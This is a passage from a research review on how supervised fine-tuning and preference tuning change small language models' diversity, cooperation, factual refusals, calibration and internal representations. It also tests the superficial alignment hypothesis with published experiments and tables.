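| SmolLM2-1.7B, cooperative choices (%) | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying into a public pool | 100 | 38 | 36 |
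| Limiting use of a shared resource | 100 | 14 | 10 |
| Paying to benefit others | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Volunteering for a task that needs one person | 100 | 38 | 30 |
| Joining a project that needs several people | 99 | 96 | 97 |

The base model chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time at every payoff, and in a game where players name a sum to claim, it stayed close to the lowest sum. A model that always picked the option in the same position on the list could behave this way regardless of the game, and it would also show no effect of history. The results therefore do not show that SFT made a generous model selfish. The base versions of DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more than 95% of the time in most of these games, so the average for base models needs the same caution.

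After SFT, SmolLM2 distinguished between games. It nearly always joined the group project, where joining is profitable if enough others join, and rarely paid to benefit others when holding back always earned more in the current round. But it hardly reacted to the size of the payoffs. In the public-goods game, its contribution rate stayed between 35% and 41% as each player's return on a contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4. Over the same range, the rate for Tülu 3 8B after SFT fell from 51% to 26%.

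DPO sometimes changed behaviour more than SFT did. In the public-goods game, Zephyr-7B contributed 48% of the time as a base model, 54% after SFT and 89% after DPO. But DPO also reduced how often the model paid to benefit others, from 27% to 15%, so it did not increase cooperation in general.

The direction of an effect can depend on the test and the final checkpoint. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade-8B through seven checkpoints. In five of the games, RLHF raised cooperation from 40% to 56% in single decisions but lowered it from 45% to 39% in repeated play with a long history. The next stage, reinforcement learning on instruction following, raised the repeated-play figure to 53%.

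### Factual claims and refusals

In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested the three published stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on factual writing. They asked each stage for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. In a test called WildHalu, they also asked for descriptions of 500 varied subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Language models split the answers into single claims and checked each one against retrieved text.

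| Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies refused, out of 500 | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Supported share of biography claims | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| Number of supported biography claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| WildHalu descriptions refused, out of 500 | 7 | 25 | 29 |
| Supported share of WildHalu claims | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |

FActScore, a common score for the biography test, rose from 34.7 to 66.3 at DPO, largely because the DPO model declined 40% of the biographies and the score counts a refusal as fully supported. Among the biographies the models did write, the average share of supported claims rose only from about 34% to 44%. Even that may overstate the gain, because the DPO model probably declined the more obscure people, which left an easier set.

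On WildHalu, where the model declined few requests, the share of supported claims fell slightly. DPO therefore seems to have had more effect on when the model answers than on how accurate its answers are. It also made the answers longer. An average biography contained about 9 supported and 21 unsupported claims after SFT, and about 17 and 21 after DPO.

The change appeared at the DPO stage, but SFT alone can also produce it. Becker and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 7B base model using only SFT on 3,468 prompts with example answers. The resulting model refused 3 biographies, and 37.3% of its claims were supported. They then questioned the base model about each factual claim in the examples, removed the claims it could not recall consistently, and substituted a refusal where too little remained. SFT on the edited examples produced 120 refusals, and 47.3% of claims were supported, close to the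 DPO checkpoint's 45.7%. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims was 82.7%, higher than at any official stage.

A second experiment, on Qwen3-4B, kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only how many of the facts in the other answers the base model could already supply. The trained model refused 214 biography requests when the base model could supply all of the facts, but only 13 when it could supply half. Training a model to state facts it can't already supply apparently teaches it to guess, even when the data also contain hundreds of refusals.

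### Stated confidence

A model's confidence can be measured by the probability it assigns to an answer or by a figure it states, such as "90% sure". The model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that base models' token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that SFT and RLHF make this calibration considerably worse. In tuned models, stated figures can be better calibrated than the probabilities, but they still tend to be too high. *BaseCal* (2026) also reports that post-training can cause overconfidence.

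Experiments on small models suggest that what the training data teaches matters more than whether the stage is SFT or preference tuning. *LoVeC* (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to attach confidence scores to the statements in long answers. The model was severely overconfident before training and remained so after SFT. DPO reduced the overconfidence, but its preference pairs came from fact-checked answers and were designed to teach better confidence scores. Ordinary preference pairs, which reward whatever raters like, may not have this effect.

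*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct further with reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The training rewarded one version only for correct answers and the other for accurate confidence as well. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA | Accuracy | Calibration error |
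| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 16.4% | 0.79 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibration | 61.3% | 0.09 |

The calibration error in the second row probably fell only because more answers were correct. Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always close to 1. On other datasets, where accuracy rose by just three points, the calibration error stayed at 0.48. Adding calibration to the reward lowered it to 0.20 on those datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy. These experiments began with models that had already gone through SFT and preference tuning, so they can't identify the stage that made the models overconfident.

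### How much of the change came with SFT

The table lists the stage with the largest observed change for each behaviour. Comparisons without a base model can only rank the stages after SFT. Some of the task scores come from separate tests of the same or closely related models.

| Behaviour | Model | Stage with the largest change | Did task ability move with it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branching factor | OLMo 2 7B | SFT | Unknown at SFT; average benchmark score rose at DPO |
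| Branching factor | OLMo 2 13B | DPO | Unknown |
| Similarity of answers | Olmo 3 7B | DPO (no base model) | Yes, MATH score rose |
| Similarity of answers | Tülu 3.1 8B | DPO (no base model) | Yes, GSM8K score rose |
| Effect of history on cooperation | SmolLM2-1.7B | SFT | Unknown |
| Effect of history on cooperation | Tülu 3 8B | SFT, narrowly | Yes, GSM8K score rose |
| Public-goods contributions | Zephyr-7B | DPO | Unknown |
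| Refusing biographies | Olmo 3 7B | DPO (no base model) | Yes, MATH score rose |
| Stated confidence | OLMo 2 7B | Not identified | Accuracy rose under both rewards in later training |

The available task scores rose during the same stage in which behaviour changed. This is evidence against treating more uniform answers or more refusals as signs of lost ability, though a model can still get worse at particular questions while its average score rises.

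SFT accounts for a large part of the loss of variety that people commonly blame on RLHF. SFT produced between two-thirds and four-fifths of the total fall in branching factor by the end of preference tuning in OLMo 2 7B and about 90% in the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF checkpoints, but only about two-fifths in OLMo 2 13B. It also produced about 70% of the change in the effect of history on cooperation on average, and almost 90% in SmolLM2-1.7B. In contrast, the jump in refusals in Olmo 3 7B came almost entirely after SFT.

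Some changes build up over both SFT and DPO. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters which of two things, such as a banjo or a car, is more similar to a third. In the few lineages with released checkpoints from successive stages, both SFT and DPO brought the answers closer to people's judgments, while RLVR had less effect. Part of the gain may come from following instructions better, since the models were told to reply with only the item's name.

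These shares also depend on the order of training. If DPO and SFT can each make a model answer in a uniform assistant style, whichever comes first will seem to cause most of that change. To measure how much DPO changes on its own, researchers would have to apply it directly to the base model and, in a parallel run, train the same base model with SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs.

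## How little it takes to turn a base model into an assistant

The Olmo 3 team used about 2.15 million example answers for SFT, but a base model can start to behave like an assistant after far fewer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference tuning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers judged the model's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

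The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from this result. In its original wording, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text includes encyclopedia entries, forum arguments, worksheets and patient explanations, and on this view tuning mostly gets the model to write the last of these.

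A follow-up experiment on conversation supports the idea well. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange, and 45.2% of its replies in longer conversations were excellent. Adding 30 example dialogues raised the share to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are very little for learning conversation from scratch, which suggests that the base model already had much of the ability.

The main result is for a model much larger than the small ones this report covers. In side experiments with a 7B model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its responses, while filtering the answers for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. But Zhou and colleagues note that training at 7B was more stable with at least 2,000 examples.

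### Prompts, answers without questions, and three rules

Some base models can give assistant-like answers without further training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt consisting of general instructions and three example exchanges in a polite, well-organised style. In the paper's ratings, base Mistral 7B with this prompt matched or beat its SFT version, and base Llama 2 70B with the prompt matched or beat its RLHF version.

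They also compared base and tuned models token by token. The tuned model wrote an answer, and the researchers checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same text so far. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of 7B models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were greetings, transitions and safety disclaimers.

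This comparison makes the base model look better than it is, because the tuned model's text already steers it towards the right response. The comparison also gives every token the same weight. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out how to change the other 5% could still be very complicated.

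In their own experiments, they removed the questions from SFT and trained Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B only on LIMA's answers. A model judge compared each with a version trained on both questions and answers, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The answer-only models won 43.3% and 43.7% of comparisons, while the base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

A model tuned only on answers never sees which question each answer belongs to, so it must have learned to match them before tuning. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave the right answer a higher probability than an answer to a different question 80.4% of the time, and SFT did not improve this (77.4%). The base model's problem was that it gave even higher probabilities to text that wasn't an answer.

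Narrow training data can have a similar effect. Llama 2 7B won 22.9% of comparisons on general requests after training only on poems, and 23.7% after training only on grade-school mathematics. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves.

Finally, the researchers left Llama 2 7B untrained and changed its token probabilities with three handwritten rules. One makes the end of the answer more likely as the answer gets longer, another penalises repeated tokens, and the third raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, such as "I" and "should". If a token's scores under the rules add up to r, its new probability is

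new probability = base probability × exp(r) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the ideal solution of the preference-tuning objective, with handwritten scores for single tokens in place of a reward for the whole answer. The rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Leaving out any one of them lowered it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so any connection between question and answer came from pretraining. But with a 24.4% win rate, the model still lost about three comparisons in four. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the answers and consider only one really good. When asked how the US states got their names, the model described the country's size and population.

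All of these experiments used models of 7B or more. An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently tested answer-only training in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* and included a smaller model. Human raters accepted 84% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B and 90% of those from Gemma 2 9B. Against versions trained on questions and answers, the 2B model won 37.6% of comparisons and the 9B model won 40.0%. The 9B model had also seen four times as much pretraining text, so size may not explain the modest difference between them. Even a 2B model can learn most of what it needs to follow instructions during pretraining.

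Ordinary SFT on 52,000 questions and answers made Llama 3.1 8B a better assistant, even though its average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9% to 56.2%.

### Gains that take more data or deeper changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges who compared open-ended answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with checkable answers instead. Their copy of Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, while their copy trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems solved 46.5%.

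When asked which model's answers were better, GPT-4o chose the LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of the problems and the other model on 0.24%. A judge can evidently prefer a chatty wrong answer to a terse correct one, which weakens any argument that uses win rates to support the hypothesis.

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several facts, scores roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. This trend must eventually stop, because no score can exceed 100%. Llama 3 8B's formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while its reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500 problems. They conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

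Their results show that 1,000 general examples are not enough to bring out a model's best performance in mathematics, but it is less clear that the extra examples taught it to reason. An and colleagues found that the slightly later Llama 3.1 8B, without tuning, solved 55.7% of GSM8K when given eight worked examples in the prompt. Llama 3 8B solved only 46.5% after training on 1,000 problems, so much of the gain from that training may have come from skills the base model already had.

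Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. They froze every layer of the base model except the last, the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. They then trained that layer to imitate the token probabilities of the RLHF-trained chat version. They call whatever the retrained layer can reproduce superficial, because the model's processing of the text before that layer stays the same.

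| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Harm score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model with URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| After SFT on LIMA data | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The new output layer removed harmful answers as completely as RLHF did and gave nearly all the gain on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, it gave 53% of the gain for the 7B model and 62% for the 13B model.

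In one of the paper's examples, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The model with the new output layer set out the calculation as neatly as the chat model but gave the total as $894, while the chat model correctly gave $694. Even when given the chat model's working, the base model ranked 8 as the most likely first digit of the total. A count of changed tokens would give this digit the same weight as any change of phrasing, even though it determines whether the answer is correct.

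Chen and colleagues therefore show that tuning changed more than the choice of words. But they classify changes by location, not size. Llama 2 7B's output layer has about 131 million parameters, far more than many LoRA adapters, and a much smaller change to earlier layers might have fixed the addition.

### Measuring the length of an adaptation

LIMA counts training examples, other researchers count changed parameters, and URIAL changes nothing but the prompt. The program lengths of Vergara-Browne and colleagues put all these on one scale. For a task T, such as GSM8K, a target score d and a model with weights w, they define the task complexity as

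C(T, d | w) = min { length(P) : score(P, w) ≥ d }

where P is any program that can use the model's weights for free. Without a language model, a program that solves 70% of GSM8K would need to contain everything required to read English and plan a calculation. With a good base model, it might contain little more than a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis becomes the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

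Nobody can compute this minimum in general, but any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit, because the shortest one can't be longer. The researchers built separate programs around prompts, training examples and adapter weights. Programs with training examples train the model on them before it answers anything. Adapter weights usually take 16 bits each. A program's length includes its script but not standard Python libraries. The researchers plotted the best score they found at each length.

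The programs use the model to compress the prompts and training examples they store. A token to which the model gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a 50% chance takes one bit and a token with a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits to store. Small models are at a disadvantage because they usually predict text less well and need more bits for the same example.

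Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, training data scored best at medium lengths, and adapters produced the longest programs. With a 4,358-bit (545-byte) program, Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of GSM8K. A prompt program's script takes 3,704 bits, which leaves about 80 bytes for compressed text in a prompt program of this length. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

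The best GSM8K score the researchers reached with SmolLM3, a 3B model, was 58.4% from the pretrained checkpoint and 82.8% from the final one. On IFEval, the best scores were 49.6% and 70.5%. The final checkpoints of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B came close to their best scores with programs of about 10,000 bits, and longer programs added very little. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, and the pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion.

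The last figure is probably much too high. The program stores a complete set of retrained weights, so it is as large as SmolLM3, which has three billion weights at 16 bits each, or about fifty billion bits. The researchers obtained those weights by training on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. In principle, a program that contains the dataset and repeats the training would give the same result at less than a thousandth of the length.

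The 24-point rise on GSM8K also needs some caution. SmolLM3's later training included synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and exercises built on IFEval's rules, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. This practice would shorten the program needed for these two tests, even if it didn't help with other tasks. Their pretrained checkpoint also comes from the end of SmolLM3's first stage, after 8 trillion tokens. The model was pretrained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before any tuning into an assistant, so we can't attribute the whole difference to SFT and preference tuning.

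If the rise is real despite these objections, it doesn't fit the simplest form of the hypothesis. No program the researchers tried, whatever its length, brought the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4%. Within their test budget, later training made the first 58 points easier to reach and the remaining 24 possible.

The definition includes a target score, so it is consistent with the continued gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A base model may need only a few hundred bytes to solve 70% of a test but a very large program to solve 95%. The definition also explains why training only the output layer is a poor test of how much a model has to learn. On Olmo 3 7B, that method produced long programs with low scores.

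Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not set a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Their curves can show that one model is easier to adapt than another, but without a threshold no curve could refute the hypothesis.

### Few examples at different sizes

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that a few examples of good reasoning helped a large model much more than smaller ones. Training on 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 (written-out chains of reasoning, often with checks and changes of direction) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct much of the performance of a reasoning model. The 1.5B and 7B versions made small gains or got worse, although they became better at predicting held-out traces. If later training mostly brings out existing abilities, the examples should have helped the small models as well as the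 large one.

The 32B model's advantage must come from what it had already learned, not from having more parameters to train. Training a LoRA adapter with about 10 million parameters, 0.03% of the full model's, also produced large gains, and a 1.5B model has many times that number. But all of these models were already assistants, so the experiment tests how easily reasoning can be added to an assistant, not how easily a base model becomes one.

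One explanation is that the small models lack the ability that the traces bring out in the large one. Another is that they have more ability than they show, but long traces are a bad way to bring it out.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, provide good evidence that long traces can do harm. They trained assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's traces and tested them on three sets of competition mathematics. After 8,000 traces, accuracy had fallen at every size, and even the 14B model had dropped from 50% to 45%. The 14B model was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5B model was slightly above its own after 32,000. Two smaller models never recovered, and after all 220,000 traces Qwen2.5 0.5B had fallen from 14% to 11% and Gemma 3 1B from 24% to 15%.

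The models seem to have picked up the style of the traces before the substance. In Qwen models of several sizes, the share of answers with signs of reflection, such as second thoughts and checks, rose from below 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B models, answers with these signs were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a ten-step answer has no errors about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step answer has none only about 37% of the time.

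To test this without difficult mathematics, Luo and colleagues gave the models sums with 5 to 15 simple operations. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The model could do this arithmetic before training, so the drop can't be explained by a missing ability. It improved again with more traces, which also suggests that the early loss was mainly in performance rather than ability.

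Small models learn better from shorter solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on the same 7,500 MATH problems with either long traces or short solutions, both written by 32B models. The table gives average scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Trained on long traces | Trained on short solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
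| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The crossover between 3B and 7B appears in both families, though the smallest gaps mean little because a single AIME 2024 problem changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The researchers always took the most likely next token, which may also have widened the gap at the smaller sizes. Luo and colleagues avoided this method because it makes models with long outputs repeat themselves.

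When Li and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short solutions, the 3B Qwen model scored 45.9, better than with either alone. A 1.5B model specialised in mathematics showed a much smaller disadvantage with long traces than the general 1.5B model did. The researchers take this as a sign that small models lack some of the knowledge on which the traces depend.

Larger models also seem to need shorter programs even when the task doesn't involve long traces. On GSM8K, where solutions are short, a program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, not far below its best score of roughly 78%. With 100,000 bits, the pretrained SmolLM3 3B and Olmo 3 7B were still far below their best scores. Some of this difference arises because the same text takes more bits to encode when the model is a weaker predictor, but that alone can't easily explain a factor of more than 20.

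Both explanations are therefore partly right, but their relative importance changes with model size. At 7B, long traces seem to be the main problem, because the model got worse at arithmetic it could already do, then surpassed its original performance with more training. The 1.5B model also recovered, but only after more than a thousand times as many traces as the 32B model needed. After that much training, it is hard to say whether the traces uncovered an ability or taught one. For models of 1B and below, the results don't show whether the models lacked the ability or failed to learn. A useful test would be to sample many answers from the small model before training, using the problems that the 32B model solves only after training on its 29 traces.

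Accuracy directly after SFT may also understate what a small model has gained. Luo and colleagues followed SFT with reinforcement learning on three Qwen models of up to 3B parameters. Using too few long traces in SFT could hold back the reinforcement learning, but using many made it faster and more successful, even where SFT had lowered accuracy.

*Scale or Reason* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) compared student models from 0.5B to 14B using the same amount of compute. Training on reasoning was among the best uses of that compute only for open-ended tasks at 7B and above. A developer may therefore have good reason not to train a 1B model on reasoning traces, even if it could learn from them.

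### What "superficial" can mean for a small model

The hypothesis holds up well for the form of an answer at 7B parameters, and probably at 2B. A base model of this size already connects questions with suitable answers, and it takes very little to make it reply, stop in time and keep a helpful tone. None of these experiments was run at half a billion parameters, where the base model may contain fewer good answers.

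The word can also suggest that tuning adds nothing new, but a short program doesn't prove that. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote a list of 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Such a list would fit in about 15 kilobytes, a tenth of the length Vergara-Browne and colleagues call surprisingly small, but a model that learned it would know 100 new facts. So a small adaptation can teach a model something new, and most of a large one can be wasted on retraining weights that were already good enough.

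Superficial changes can still be important. A single wrong digit ruined the pastry bill, and a change to one layer removed harmful answers from Llama 2 7B. Changes that are easy to make may also be easy to undo. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training. This weakness matters when a developer has deliberately locked some of a model's abilities.

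Most of this evidence concerns SFT. LIMA and the answer-only models learned from example answers, and the three rules replaced that training. RLHF was involved only through finished models, such as DaVinci003 and Llama 2's chat versions, which the researchers used for comparison or imitated. These experiments therefore don't show how much a small model gains when preference tuning follows SFT. The 29 traces that transformed a 32B model also did little or nothing for its 1.5B relative, so if a few examples don't improve a small model, an evaluator has learned very little about what that model can do.

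## Evidence from weights and internal activations

When a tuned model fails at something its base model could do, it may have lost the ability or only stopped using it. Test scores often can't separate these cases, but anyone with both models can also compare their internals. For every token, a language model keeps an internal state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer reads these states and adds to them, and the output layer then scores the possible next tokens. Tuning changes the weights, which determine what each layer adds.

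### What each comparison can prove

Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the complete change that tuning made to the weights. Researchers can add only part of this difference to the base model and see how its behaviour changes. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance, because many tiny changes can together have a large effect.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. If it works on new examples, the states contain information about that property. But the model may not use that information, and it may not have computed anything beyond what was in the prompt, since a property that is obvious from the prompt's words can usually be predicted from the states too.

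A successful probe also doesn't show that the model loses information on the way to its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the correct answer is A half the time and B the other half. A model always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It answers A every time, so it is wrong on half the questions. A probe could find the right answer in the model's internal state every time, but B's score also reveals it. In a test on questions that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, a classifier trained on the model's final state had no detectable advantage over one trained on its answer scores.

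Swapping parts between the base and tuned models gives causal evidence. Researchers can feed the output of one model's lower layers into the other's upper layers (model stitching), or copy the internal states of chosen tokens from one model into the other partway through (activation patching). The two models' states remain largely compatible because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. If the base model gives the tuned model's answers after receiving one part, that part is enough to transfer the change. The change may still arise earlier in the network, because copied states include the effects of all earlier layers. The combined model can also behave unlike either original.

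### Wrappers and bypassed features

Early work of this kind suggested that tuning mostly leaves old abilities in place. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied artificial tasks with known rules and found that further training rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. The model usually learned a small transformation on top of them, called a wrapper, that made them look different from outside. When the researchers trained the model on a task that needed a wrapped ability, it began using that ability again after only a few updates. They warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training in the same way.

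In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with about 350 million parameters, less toxic. They first trained a probe on about 500,000 online comments, and it recognised toxic ones with 94% accuracy. Then they searched the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for vectors similar to the probe's direction. How much of each vector a layer adds to the internal state depends on the state it receives. The vectors they found made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the final state lowered the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

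DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The toxic vectors barely changed, but small changes across many layers shifted the internal states so that the model added less of these vectors. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They made the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

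The training was short and narrow, which may have helped preserve the old vectors. It stopped after about 6,000 pairs, and the researchers had produced the toxic answers by steering GPT-2 with their own probe. Broader preference tuning could change more of the network.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines this account with Llama-3-8B. Each question came with a passage that contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, and the preferred answer follows the passage. The researchers switched off one attention layer at a time (attention moves information between tokens) and measured how much the model's preference between that answer and the alternative changed. On 283 of 300 questions, at least one layer clearly shifted the model towards the preferred answer while another clearly shifted it away.

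After DPO, a layer's effect had changed by an average of 1.00 on a scale where one unit multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 2.7. The average effect had reversed direction in eight of the 32 layers. DPO had therefore reorganised much of the computation, but 11 layers still lowered the odds of the preferred answer. This is compatible with the GPT-2 result because a layer's effect depends on the states it receives as well as on its weights, so the effect can reverse even if tuning hardly changes the layer.

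Zhang, Guo and colleagues also tried to replace DPO with small additions to the internal states, using between 256 and 16,384 adjustable numbers and leaving all the model's weights fixed. In GPT-J-6B, these additions raised the share of summaries that a judge preferred to human-written ones from 44.4% to 61.7%, compared with 62.1% for DPO. That few numbers can't hold much new knowledge about summarising, so the model probably already had most of the ability after SFT. On the passage questions, the result depended heavily on where the additions acted. When they acted throughout the answer, Llama-3-8B's reply contained the preferred answer 81.9% of the time but never matched it exactly.

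### Loading parts of a weight change

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, divide the weight change itself. They use singular value decomposition, which writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one direction, v, in the layer's input and adds one direction, u, to the layer's output. The number σ is the pattern's strength, and the strongest patterns come first.

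The reference run used preference tuning on Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA adapters, which allowed at most 64 patterns per matrix. Between steps 31 and 837, the strength of the largest pattern grew from 0.0014 to 0.0170 and that of the third from 0.0007 to 0.0059. The weaker patterns did not disappear, and the effective number of patterns, an entropy-based count similar to the branching factor, fell only from 43.6 to 42.0. The same result appeared in 12 other settings, with models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

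To find out what the strong patterns do, the researchers used DPO to train two adapters from the same base model, one on tasks that favoured direct answers and the other on tasks that favoured multi-step solutions. They split each adapter into its 16 strongest patterns and the remainder, then loaded each part alone. The table shows averages over two wordings of each test. The trap tasks are meant to catch shortcuts and needlessly long solutions.

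| Accuracy (%) | Tasks like the training data | Unfamiliar tasks | Trap tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 14.5 | 6.2 | 29.2 |
| Direct run, whole adapter | 22.8 | 5.3 | 50.0 |
| Direct run, 16 strongest patterns | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Direct run, remainder | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.9 |
| Multi-step run, whole adapter | 23.0 | 2.1 | 49.9 |
| Multi-step run, 16 strongest patterns | 4.3 | 16.0 | 45.0 |
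| Multi-step run, remainder | 14.5 | 6.2 | 28.2 |

The remainder alone left the model almost unchanged, so the strongest patterns account for the visible change. But in the direct run, the strongest patterns alone made the model worse than the base model on every test. Accuracy rose only when the remainder was also present, with a gain of eight points on familiar tasks, so the two parts clearly depend on each other.

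Some of the harm may be due to formatting. The scoring program counted only an exact answer after a fixed marker, so a model that solved the problem but left out the marker got no credit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also don't name the base model for this experiment, so it is hard to say what model size the result applies to.

A further experiment restricted learning by keeping only the 16 strongest patterns after every update. On familiar tasks in a related test, ordinary training raised accuracy from 13.9% to 27.8% in the direct run and 32.5% in the multi-step run. Restricted training reached only 16.3% and 19.8%, respectively, and its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell below the base model's. A model apparently needs the weaker patterns to learn the full solution, even though they seem to do nothing on their own.

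The opposite experiment removed the 16 strongest patterns after every update. Both models finished with exactly the base model's average scores on all three kinds of task. The procedure may have erased nearly everything the models learned at each step, so the result doesn't show that models can't learn from weak patterns.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with models' own answers in six base models and their tuned versions. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and only one was above 8 billion. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock compared the probabilities that each model gave to the words for "AI" and "human", and measured sensitivity with a statistic from psychology called d′:

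d′ = √2 z(A)

Here A is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text, and z converts this chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. d′ is 0 when A is 50%, 1 when A is 76%, and −1 when A is 24%. A negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A model that answers "human" to everything can still have a high d′, because d′ depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

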